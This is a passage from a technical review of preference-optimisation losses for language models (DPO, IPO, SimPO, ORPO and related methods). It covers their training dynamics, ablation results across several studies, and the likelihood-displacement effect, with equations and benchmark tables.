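When each pair has one label, $R_{\text{data}}$ is zero and every version tries to widen the gap without limit, so the shared optimum is a poor guide to training. The versions also weight pairs very differently. With $h(R)=(R-1)^2$, the weight with respect to $z$ is $2(e^{-2z}+e^{z})$, which grows as the policy separates the pair, whereas DPO's weight shrinks. Kim and colleagues add a version with two parameters that control the gradient's overall size and how it varies with $R$. They report a length-controlled win rate of 55.9% on AlpacaEval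 2 with Llama 3 8B Instruct.

### How the gap changes over time

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, study the path of training as well as its endpoint. They consider a model with only two possible responses and follow the gradient in continuous time. Let $D=\Delta-g$ be the policy gap measured from the reference. Under DPO, after rescaling time,

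$$\frac{dD}{dt}=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta D).$$

Substituting $u=e^{\beta D}$ gives $du/dt=\beta^2u/(1+u)$, whose solution is $u+\log u=\beta^2t+C$. For large $t$, $D\approx\frac1\beta\log(\beta^2t)$. The gap $D$ grows without bound, but each further increase of $1/\beta$ multiplies the total training time by about 2.7. Under IPO the equation for $D$ is linear, and $D$ approaches $1/(2\tau)$ exponentially.

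A constant margin replaces the weight by $\sigma(\gamma-\beta D)$, which is still positive for every finite gap, so it doesn't create a stopping point. Label noise does. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are wrong, the average DPO push is proportional to

$$(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(-\beta D)-\varepsilon\,\sigma(\beta D)=\sigma(-\beta D)-\varepsilon,$$

which is zero at $D=\frac1\beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. This is the logistic column of the earlier table with $p=1-\varepsilon$. IPO's stopping point moves to $(1-2\varepsilon)/(2\tau)$.

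In the main experiment, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane trained Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. By step 2,000 the DPO gap had reached 1,540, while the IPO gap stayed near its predicted value of 5. Across all seven models they tried, DPO gaps ranged from 204 to 1,540 and IPO gaps from 0.5 to 7.2. Changing $\tau$ moved the IPO gap roughly as predicted, with an average error of 33%.

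The evidence for logarithmic growth is weaker. With $\beta=0.1$ and a gap of 1,540, an isolated pair has a weight of about $10^{-67}$, so its own gradient can't explain the growth. Other pairs that share the same parameters, or the optimiser's rescaling of small gradients, must contribute. The DPO gap at step 1,000 also ranged from 152 to 2,219 across four random seeds.

To connect the theory to full training, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane replace $\beta$ with a fitted value $\beta_{\text{eff}}$. For the 500 problems, they fit $\beta_{\text{eff}} = \beta/4.4$ on the run without noise and use the same value for the noisy runs.

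| Wrong labels | Predicted DPO gap, $\beta=0.1$ | Predicted gap, $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | no limit | 1,041 |
| 5% | 29 | 130 | 114 |
| 10% | 22 | 97 | 97 |
| 20% | 14 | 61 | 64 |

One fitted number accounts well for three noise levels, but it doesn't carry over to other datasets. The fit on the full mathematics data is $\beta/1.9$. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane acknowledge that they can't predict the number in advance.

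### Label smoothing and a gap of 29 nats per token

Label smoothing has the same effect as noise without changing any labels. It treats each label as if it were wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Applied to SimPO, this gives

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(z)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-z),\qquad z=\beta(M-\gamma').$$

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane call the method TPO-S and use $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma'=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$. They predict a gap of $\frac{1}{0.1}\log19\approx29$, or 29.9 with the margin included.

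SimPO's score is an average, so this is 29.9 nats per token. Even if the policy gave every token of the winner a probability of 1, the loser's tokens would need a typical probability of $10^{-13}$. Choosing tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 gives each a log-probability of −11.8, so the policy would have to make the loser far less probable than random choice would. This is mathematically possible, but ordinary preference training is unlikely to get close.

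At realistic gaps, smoothing barely changes the loss. It always subtracts 0.05 from the pair weight. With $M=2$, ten times the gap in the running example, this lowers the weight from 0.463 to 0.413, and the weight reaches zero only at $M=29.9$. Because $\beta$ is so small, the weights also vary little between pairs, so TPO-S is close to a linear loss on the average log-probability gap.

The experiment that varied $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.2 doesn't show training settling at the predicted gaps either. The final gap fell from 1,605 to 341 as $\varepsilon$ increased, and was 832 at $\varepsilon=0.05$. A per-token gap of 832 is not credible, so these figures are probably sums over tokens. If the code applied the loss to per-token averages, the predicted gap at $\varepsilon=0.05$ would sum to about 6,000 over a 200-token response, far more than 832, which is about 4 nats per token. If it applied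 the loss to sums, the predicted gap would be about 30, and the final gap was about 28 times that.

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane attribute the mismatch to a smaller $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ on this dataset of 60,000 pairs, and call this consistent with their scaling trend. But in their earlier fits $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ rose with the amount of data. Interactions between pairs can't easily explain the mismatch either, because the smoothed loss has zero gradient when every pair is at its stopping point. The gaps shrink as $\varepsilon$ increases, which fits the theory, but this result comes from one seed, and smoothing would also slow the gap's growth well before any stopping point.

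The benchmark results are on IFEval, which uses automatic checks to test whether a model follows instructions. The table gives mean accuracy over five seeds, in per cent. cDPO is DPO with label smoothing.

| Model | TPO-S | SimPO | DPO | cDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 66.8 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.4 | 60.9 | 60.6 | 59.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 76.5 | 73.9 | 71.9 | 70.6 |

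TPO-S has the highest mean on all three models, although its lead over SimPO on the first could easily be noise ($p=0.36$). Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane conclude that the predicted stopping point is usable in practice, but the scores support this only if training reached that point. TPO-S's settings do work well on these models, but smoothing may not be the reason, because the SimPO runs also used a margin of 1.0 instead of 0.5 and, if they followed SimPO's published defaults, a much larger $\beta$.

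cDPO is a better test of whether a finite stopping point helps, because its predicted gap of 29 nats is a sum over the whole response and well within reach. Smoothing lowered DPO's score on every model. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane suggest that the frozen reference already limits DPO's gap, which conflicts with their own theorem that it grows without bound. For SimPO, a more informative experiment would keep $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$ and add smoothing of 0.05. The predicted stopping point would then be 1.7 nats per token, low enough to check whether the gap actually stops there.

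## Experiments that change one component at a time

To measure what a component contributes, researchers have to train two models that differ only in that component, using the same starting model, preference pairs and evaluation. The two models usually need different hyperparameters, because the best $\beta$ and learning rate depend on the loss, so a fair comparison requires equal tuning effort for each. It also requires repeating the training with several random seeds, because one loss can outperform another by chance in a single run. These experiments take a lot of compute. A single run by Gorbatovski and colleagues took three to six hours on eight GPUs, and their whole study used 651 GPU-days.

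Most of the results below come from AlpacaEval 2, in which a model answers 805 questions and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, so the benchmark computes a length-controlled win rate. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the question, the model and the difference in length, then sets that difference to zero. Win rates in this section are length-controlled unless stated otherwise.

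### SimPO's ablations

In 2024, Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other losses in four settings. In two settings, they fine-tuned the pretrained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues, and then trained on UltraFeedback's own preference pairs. In the other two, they started from the instruction-tuned versions and built pairs from each model's responses. They tuned the hyperparameters for every loss, and they started ORPO from the same SFT models as the others because it did better from those than from a pretrained model.

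SimPO had the highest win rate in all four settings, 3.8 to 6.4 points above DPO. It also led in three of the four on Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical questions. CPO led in the fourth, with 22.6% to SimPO's 21.0%, but its answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's, and Arena-Hard does not correct for length.

They then removed SimPO's components one at a time:

| Loss | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct |
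|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with $\gamma=0$ | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |

Length normalisation matters most in SimPO. Without it, the loss is CPO's preference term with a margin, and it did worse than DPO on both models. The margin added 4.7 points on one model and only 1.2 on the other.

SimPO with $\gamma=0$ still beat DPO, by 1.7 and 4.1 points. The two losses differ in both length normalisation and the reference model, so the ablation can't show which difference is responsible. Separating their effects requires keeping DPO's reference model and adding SimPO's other components. Meng and colleagues did this in an appendix they added in July 2024, and Zhao and colleagues did it with more components.

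Meng and colleagues also varied the margin $\gamma$. As they increased it, SimPO ranked more held-out pairs correctly, and the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell. The win rate rose and then fell, so a loss that ranks given responses more accurately doesn't necessarily train a model to write better ones.

### Adding components to DPO

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three epochs. They built preference pairs from the model's own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, as Meng and colleagues had, and ranked the responses with the reward model ArmoRM. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B Instruct judged the trained models. Each judge's choices match those of human annotators in about two-thirds of comparisons.

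DPO's win rate was 41.88% with GPT-4 as the judge and 57.78% with Llama. LN-DPO's win rates were 44.27% and 61.37%, respectively. The table shows how many percentage points each addition raised or lowered these win rates.

| Component | Added to DPO, GPT-4 | Added to DPO, Llama | Added to LN-DPO, GPT-4 | Added to LN-DPO, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | +2.39 | +3.59 | – | – |
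| Constant margin | −0.18 | +1.23 | −1.50 | −0.38 |
| Mixed reference | −1.70 | +2.89 | +3.18 | +0.54 |
| Squared link | −2.35 | +0.35 | – | – |
| Supervised term | – | – | −4.37 | −0.95 |
| Contextual scaling | −0.74 | +2.28 | +1.65 | +0.51 |
| Rejection sampling | +0.99 | +1.08 | −1.05 | −0.34 |

The mixed reference interpolates between LN-DPO and SimPO. Contextual scaling multiplies the argument of the loss by a factor that depends on the reference model's uncertainty about the next token. Rejection sampling changes which sampled responses go into a pair but leaves the loss unchanged.

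Length normalisation is the only change to the loss that helped DPO under both judges. Adding the margin, the mixed reference, the squared link or contextual scaling to DPO helped under one judge and hurt under the other. Every change to LN-DPO had an effect in the same direction under both judges, but the effects were much smaller under the Llama judge.

Many of these differences are also small compared with the uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues report a $\sigma$ of 0.7 to 0.8 points for length-controlled rates and about 1.45 for raw rates, but they don't define $\sigma$. The raw value is close to what sampling 805 questions would produce, so $\sigma$ is probably a standard error that leaves out variation between training runs. If the errors are independent, the difference between two length-controlled rates has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The gain from length normalisation is then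 a little over two standard errors, and the effect of adding a margin to DPO is indistinguishable from zero.

Some of these comparisons change more than one thing, according to the published hyperparameters. LN-DPO used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and DPO used $3\times10^{-7}$, so part of the 2.39-point difference may come from the higher learning rate. The run that added a margin to DPO used $\gamma=0.001$, which can change a pair weight by at most 0.00025, and also halved $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.005, so it mainly tests $\beta$. A sweep over larger margins gives better evidence of the margin's effect, and in that sweep DPO's win rate fell steadily as $\gamma$ increased.

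For LN-DPO, the margin $\gamma$ was 0.05, with $\beta=10$. If $\gamma$ stands outside $\beta$, as in the paper's formula, the margin changes a pair's weight by at most 0.0125. A 1.50-point drop from such a small change would suggest that chance alone can produce differences that large. If $\gamma$ is instead a per-token target, it is multiplied by $\beta$, and the resulting margin of 0.5 could have a real effect.

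The mixed reference used $\alpha=0.25$ and $\gamma=0.1$. Under the first reading, mixing mostly weakens the reference. With $\beta=10$, the running example's margin is 0.5 under LN-DPO and $0.25\times0.5+0.75\times0.1=0.2$ under the mixture. The 3.18-point gain would then be evidence for a smaller reference margin at least as much as for an added constant.

Zhao and colleagues combined length normalisation, the mixed reference, contextual scaling and a change to the learning-rate warm-up in RainbowPO, which reached 51.66%. Removing length normalisation lowered this by 5.98 points, removing contextual scaling by 3.14 and removing the mixed reference by 1.14. However, the version without the mixed reference scored higher with the Llama judge. The benefit of the mixed reference therefore depends on what else is in the loss, whereas length normalisation helped in every test with both judges.

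They also compared complete losses after a single epoch, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| RainbowPO | SimPO | DPO | IPO | CPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.08 | 47.96 | 37.95 | 34.80 | 31.89 | 22.91 |

After one epoch, ORPO scored about the same as the model before any preference training (22.92%), and SimPO led DPO by 10 points. After three epochs and further tuning, DPO reached 43.65% and SimPO 48.40%, so SimPO's lead had more than halved. With the Llama judge, it shrank from 6.5 points to 0.8. Comparing losses after one epoch favours those that learn quickly, and SimPO gains little from further epochs.

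### Giving supervised training its own stage

Gorbatovski and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested whether ORPO and ASFT work better when supervised and preference training are combined or done in two stages. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, using the preferred responses for supervised fine-tuning and the response pairs for preference training. The single-stage runs lasted up to two epochs, which kept the total amount of training similar to that of the two-stage runs.

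| Training | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, with the supervised term | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| SFT first, then the full loss | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| SFT first, then the preference term alone | 24.1 | 16.4 |

DPO reached 23.4% after the same SFT stage, so ORPO's preference term does about as well as DPO without the supervised term. The lower two rows differ mainly in the supervised term, and removing it raised ORPO's score by 10.7 points and ASFT's by 5.0. Zhao and colleagues' result for LN-DPO supports the same conclusion.

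One likely reason is that the supervised term keeps raising the probability of the preferred responses throughout training, and the model here had already trained on those responses. But a supervised term did improve DPO in Xu and colleagues' translation experiments.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also gave both losses a coefficient $\beta$, which multiplies the log-odds inside the logistic function. Writing $\varphi_w$ and $\varphi_l$ for the log-odds of the two responses, the preference terms become

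$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\varphi_w-\beta\varphi_l\big)\quad\text{for ORPO},\qquad -\log\sigma(\beta\varphi_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta\varphi_l)\quad\text{for ASFT}.$$

The original versions of ORPO and ASFT have $\beta=1$. With Llama 3.1 8B, tuning $\beta$ added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On TL;DR summaries with Llama 3.2 3B, it added 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. Comparisons that tune $\beta$ for DPO but leave it at 1 for ORPO therefore underrate ORPO.

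Llama 3.1 8B was given supervised fine-tuning on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat before preference training. For most losses, 5% to 10% of the data was enough to reach at least 95% of the full-data win rate. Between 1% and 5%, DPO and IPO did better than most other losses. Both use a reference model and sum log-probabilities over tokens, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference model.

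### Pairwise and pointwise losses

With the supervised terms gone, Gorbatovski and colleagues sorted eight losses into two groups. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, as in DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. A pointwise loss adds a function of the winner's score to a function of the loser's, as in ASFT. The study also includes three pointwise losses that use DPO's log-ratio $r$ as the score:

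- NCA (Noise Contrastive Alignment) minimises $-\log\sigma(\beta r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta r_l)$.
- APO-Zero minimises $-\sigma(\beta r_w)+\sigma(\beta r_l)$.
- Cal-DPO pulls $r_w$ towards $1/(2\beta)$ and $r_l$ towards $-1/(2\beta)$. It also contains a pairwise DPO term, so it is strictly a hybrid.

The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which were fine-tuned on UltraChat and then trained with each loss on UltraFeedback, using at least six values of $\beta$ and usually three or four learning rates. SimPO was tuned less on the 8B model, with one learning rate and $\gamma/\beta$ fixed at 0.5. The experiments also included a test without a model judge, in which Qwen 2.5 models were trained on mathematics problems and scored by their average accuracy on six benchmarks. The table gives all results in per cent.

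| Loss | Type | 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 8B, mean of best three runs | 8B, Arena-Hard | 14B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
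| NCA | pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

With both the 8B model and Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on both chat benchmarks. The average difference between the two groups on AlpacaEval 2 was 5.1 points at 8B but only 0.5 at 3B. On TL;DR, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90% and 93%, which leaves little room for differences, and the eighth, ASFT, had 87.2%.

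The order within the pairwise group is much less certain. ORPO's best run had the highest win rate at 8B, but the mean of its best three runs was below DPO's.

Gorbatovski and colleagues support the grouping with a permutation test. There are 70 ways to split eight losses into two groups of four, so a perfect separation has $p=1/70=0.014$. The test shows that the ranking matches the labels, but it doesn't measure how much each score would change if the models were retrained.

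More convincing evidence comes from comparisons that keep the score fixed. ORPO's preference term and ASFT both use log-odds, and ORPO led by 7.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 at 8B. Gorbatovski and colleagues also built pairwise and pointwise versions of two other scores, one from AlphaPO and one from f-DPO, a family of losses that replaces the KL penalty with other divergences. The f-DPO score was $-\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. The mathematics results were:

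| Score | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| f-DPO | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise version did better in all six comparisons, although the differences at 7B are close to the variation between the four random seeds.

The same table also weakens the study's conclusion that the choice of score is secondary. At 14B, DPO beat the pairwise f-DPO loss by 4.4 points, more than any difference between a pairwise loss and its pointwise counterpart at that size. Log-ratios and log-odds do about equally well, but not every score matches them. The experiment also can't separate the effects of length normalisation and the reference model, since the log-odds losses both average over tokens and drop the reference.

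IPO's strong results conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that the squared link made DPO worse. The $\beta$ values selected at 8B may explain why the link mattered so little here. DPO used 0.003, far below the common 0.1, and IPO used 0.001, which puts its target 500 nats above the reference gap. Once a pair's gap has grown by 100 nats, DPO still gives the pair 85% of its initial weight and IPO gives it 80%. Both losses are almost linear over that range, so they weight pairs in nearly the same way.

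### Does prompt-specific bias explain the difference?

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the advantage of pairwise losses to how they treat a prompt's average score. Raising both responses' scores by the same amount generally changes a pointwise loss but never changes a pairwise one. In the running example, ASFT with $\beta=1$ pushes the winner's log-odds up with a factor of 0.63 and the loser's down with a factor of 0.30, so the loss would fall if both rose together.

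They hypothesise that pointwise training uses some of the model's capacity to shift these averages, which doesn't improve the ranking. If a task is easy, the model has capacity to spare, and if it is too hard, the model can't complete the shift anyway, so in both cases neither type of loss has an advantage. Pairwise losses should do better only at intermediate difficulty.

To test this, they trained tiny neural networks with one to eight hidden units on synthetic pairs. For half of the prompts, they added 0.9 to the scores of both responses, which doesn't affect which one is better. Pairwise and pointwise losses were equally accurate without this shift. When it was added, pointwise losses removed more of the difference between prompts but ranked pairs less accurately in networks with three units. The results overlapped in networks with one unit, and the gap disappeared in those with more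 than four.

This supports the mechanism in a small model, but the evidence that it applies to language models is weaker. The study treats TL;DR as easy, and UltraFeedback as intermediate for the 8B model and too hard for the 3B model. It doesn't measure difficulty independently of the results, so almost any pattern could fit the hypothesis. In the trained 8B models, prompts accounted for a larger share of the variation in scores under pairwise losses, as the hypothesis predicts, but the 3B results were mixed.

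The chosen values of $\beta$ raise a further difficulty. The toy experiment fixed $\beta=1$, but the best values for the pointwise losses on the 8B model were far smaller. When $\beta s$ is small for both scores,

$$-\log\sigma(\beta s_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta s_l)\approx 2\log2-\frac{\beta}{2}(s_w-s_l),$$

which depends only on the difference. In this limit, ASFT is a pairwise loss. NCA behaves similarly. At its selected $\beta$ of 0.0003, if both responses have lost 200 nats relative to the reference, its factors are 0.27 on the winner and 0.24 on the loser. The incentive to shift both scores together is therefore quite weak.

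The losses still differ in how quickly their gradients shrink as a pair gets easier. Suppose the loser's average log-probability in the running example falls from −1.2 to −3.0. With ORPO's selected $\beta$ of 0.5, the factor on the loser's log-odds halves, from 0.46 to 0.23. With ASFT's $\beta$ of 0.1, it only drops from 0.48 to 0.43. Gorbatovski and colleagues also mention that pointwise losses continue to produce gradients on easy pairs, and at these settings that may matter more than the prompt averages.

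The learning rates also complicate the comparison. At 8B, DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate tested, while APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest, so a wider search could have improved either group.

### How far SimPO's lead holds up

The table compares the results for DPO and SimPO. The mathematics rows give the share of correct answers, and the other rows give AlpacaEval 2 win rates with GPT-4 as the judge.

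| Study | Starting model | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B Base | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Base | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, one epoch | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, three epochs | 43.7 | 48.4 |
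| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 26.8 | 27.7 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B, mathematics | 30.2 | 28.9 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 14B, mathematics | 32.8 | 31.5 |

Tuning accounts for at least part of the disagreement. The clearest case is Mistral 7B Base, which two of the studies trained on the same two datasets. SimPO scored 21.5% in Meng and colleagues' study and 23.1% in Gorbatovski and colleagues' later one, while IPO rose from 11.8% to 24.5%. On the 8B Llama base models (Llama 3 in the earlier study, Llama 3.1 in the later one), DPO rose by 8.6 points and SimPO by 5.7. ORPO rose from 12.2% to 28.3% after the later study removed its supervised term and added a tuned $\beta$. SimPO's advantage in 2024 was therefore partly due to baselines that had been tuned but had not reached their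 best settings.

That can't be the whole explanation, because SimPO has kept its lead in some later tests. In Jang and colleagues' 2026 comparison, which also tuned each method, SimPO beat DPO by four to seven points in all four settings. Yang and colleagues, in the same year, found a gap of less than a point between the two on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Data may matter. In the instruct settings, the model writes the responses and a reward model chooses the winners. Meng and colleagues report that using a stronger reward model improved results considerably. No study in the table varies the data while tuning DPO and SimPO equally, so it is unknown how much the data affects the gap between them.

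The choice of judge matters too. In Zhao and colleagues' three-epoch comparison, SimPO's lead nearly vanished when Llama was the judge. On raw win rates, SimPO was 0.6 points ahead with GPT-4 as the judge and 1.7 points behind with Llama. DPO's answers were about a quarter longer than SimPO's, which means much of SimPO's lead depends on how the benchmark corrects for length. On the mathematics problems, which need no judge or length correction, SimPO scored lowest of the four main pairwise losses at both model sizes.

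Different chat benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. With Mistral 7B, Gorbatovski and colleagues found IPO ahead of SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 24.5% to 23.1%, but SimPO ahead on Arena-Hard by 22.3% to 15.9%. The much smaller MT-Bench barely separates the methods, and Meng and colleagues found differences on it so small that they might be random.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports a further comparison on MT-Bench, with GPT-5.4-mini scoring the answers out of 10. The researchers trained three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

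| Model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.59 | 4.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.62 | 2.12 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.33 | 5.41 |

The MT-Bench scores of DPO and SimPO differ by at most 0.17, and neither loss improved SmolLM3. MT-Bench separates methods too poorly for these scores to favour either one. ORPO's collapse on Llama is far too large to be benchmark noise. But ORPO matched DPO on SmolLM3, and Gorbatovski and colleagues successfully used its preference term to train a Llama 3.2 3B model, which they had first fine-tuned from the pretrained version. The collapse is therefore more likely to come from the training set-up or the supervised term than from the odds ratio, although the two studies started from different versions of the model.

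## What the connections explain about training

Researchers often run DPO with $\beta=0.1$, while LN-DPO and SimPO runs use values from about 2 to 10. The scales differ because DPO's $\beta$ multiplies a sum over tokens, while the other two methods multiply an average. If the chosen and rejected responses both have $n$ tokens, LN-DPO with coefficient $\beta$ is exactly DPO with coefficient $\beta/n$. LN-DPO with $\beta=2$ therefore matches DPO with $\beta=0.1$ only when both responses have 20 tokens. At 200 tokens, LN-DPO with $\beta=10$ matches DPO with $\beta=0.05$. When the two responses differ in length, no conversion of $\beta$ makes the losses equal.

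The value of $\beta$ and the use of length normalisation determine how far the policy gap must grow beyond the reference gap before a pair loses most of its weight. At an argument of 2, the weight is 0.12. DPO with $\beta=0.1$ reaches this point after 20 nats. For two 200-token responses, LN-DPO reaches it after 200 nats (1 per token) with $\beta=2$, and after 40 nats with $\beta=10$. LN-DPO therefore lets training widen the gap further in this example, even though its $\beta$ values are larger. SimPO uses the same per-token scale, but it measures the policy gap from $\gamma/\beta$ per token instead of from the reference gap.

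The reference model changes only the pair weight, so under the logistic link, changing the reference multiplies a pair's update by a positive number. The reference, the target margin and $\beta$ therefore don't affect whether a small step on a single pair raises or lowers the winner's probability.

### How a winner can lose probability

The preferred response often becomes less probable during training, even as the loss decreases and the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It seems odd, because the gradient of every loss in this family includes a term that raises the preferred response's probability.

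Suppose a model had one independent parameter $\theta_y$ for each response, with $\pi(y\mid x)$ proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. A DPO step adds some amount $s>0$ to the winner's parameter, subtracts $s$ from the loser's and leaves the rest alone. The winner's new probability is

$$\pi_w'=\frac{\pi_w e^{s}}{\pi_w e^{s}+\pi_l e^{-s}+(1-\pi_w-\pi_l)}.$$

The denominator is a weighted average of $e^s$, $e^{-s}$ and 1, so it is smaller than $e^s$ and the winner's probability rises, whatever the step size. The exception is with averaged scores, where the winner's probability can fall, but only if the winner is more than twice as long as the loser and some third response already has nearly all the probability.

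In a neural network, by contrast, responses share parameters and their gradients can overlap, which is how ORPO's winners could fall in the earlier analysis. Here, let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two summed log-probabilities. A small gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes them by approximately

$$\eta w\beta\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \eta w\beta\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big).$$

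Subtracting the second change from the first gives $\eta w\beta\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2$, so the gap can't shrink. But the winner's probability falls whenever $g_w\cdot g_l>\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) derives this condition and calls the coupling between the two gradients "gradient entanglement". The loser's probability rises instead if $g_w\cdot g_l>\lVert g_l\rVert^2$.

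The inner product of the two gradients can't exceed the product of their norms, so the winner's probability can fall only if the loser has the larger gradient. Long losers tend to have larger gradients because more tokens contribute. Improbable losers do too, because a token's gradient is usually larger when the model gives that token a low probability. Training makes the loser less probable, so it can make displacement more likely in later steps.

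SimPO and LN-DPO divide each gradient by length. The winner's log-probability then changes in proportion to

$$\frac{\lVert g_w\rVert^2}{|y_w|}-\frac{g_w\cdot g_l}{|y_l|},$$

and it falls when

$$\frac{g_w\cdot g_l}{\lVert g_w\rVert^2}>\frac{|y_l|}{|y_w|}.$$

In the running example the threshold is $100/200=0.5$, compared with 1 for DPO. If the ratio on the left were 0.7, DPO would raise this winner's probability and SimPO would lower it, because SimPO compares average log-probabilities per token. If both summed log-probabilities fell by 20 nats, DPO's argument would not change, but the gap between the averages would widen from 0.2 to 0.3, because the winner's drop is spread over twice as many tokens.

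The table extends the comparison to the other losses. For each loss, it gives the value that $g_w\cdot g_l/\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ must exceed for the winner's probability to fall, first in the running example and then with the two lengths swapped and the averages unchanged.

| Loss | Winner 200 tokens, loser 100 | Winner 100 tokens, loser 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, CPO's preference term, IPO below its target | 1 | 1 |
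| LN-DPO, SimPO | 0.5 | 2 |
| ORPO's preference term | 0.55 | 2.2 |
| Full ORPO, $\lambda=0.1$ | 8.8 | 35 |
| Full CPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 11 | about 12 million |

Supervised terms raise the threshold a great deal. Once a pair passes IPO's target, IPO reverses its update, so a displaced winner can recover.

A lower threshold doesn't necessarily mean that SimPO displaces long winners more often than short ones, because the overlap between the gradients also depends on length. In terms of the gradients of the average log-probabilities, $\bar g_w$ and $\bar g_l$, SimPO's condition for displacement is $\bar g_w\cdot\bar g_l>\lVert\bar g_w\rVert^2$ at any length. DPO's has an extra factor of $|y_w|/|y_l|$ on the right, so by this measure it is harder to meet when the winner is longer than the loser and easier when the winner is shorter.

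The conditions describe one small step of plain gradient descent on one pair. Larger steps, other pairs and the optimiser can all change the result. In Yuan, Zeng and colleagues' synthetic tests with added suffixes, the winner's probability fell even though the condition predicted that it wouldn't.

### Why the probability can move to the opposite answer

Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to a single prompt with one-token responses. They used prompts from Persona, a dataset that asks whether the model agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the winner's probability at the start and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts, for some of the pairs.

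| Model | Winner | Loser | Winner's probability | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of yes |

Displacement is harmless in the last row because the probability goes to answers with the same meaning. In the other rows, some of it goes to answers that contradict the winner. Razin and colleagues found similar results with IPO and with models that had no supervised fine-tuning. Displacement can therefore occur without a large dataset, long responses or supervised fine-tuning.

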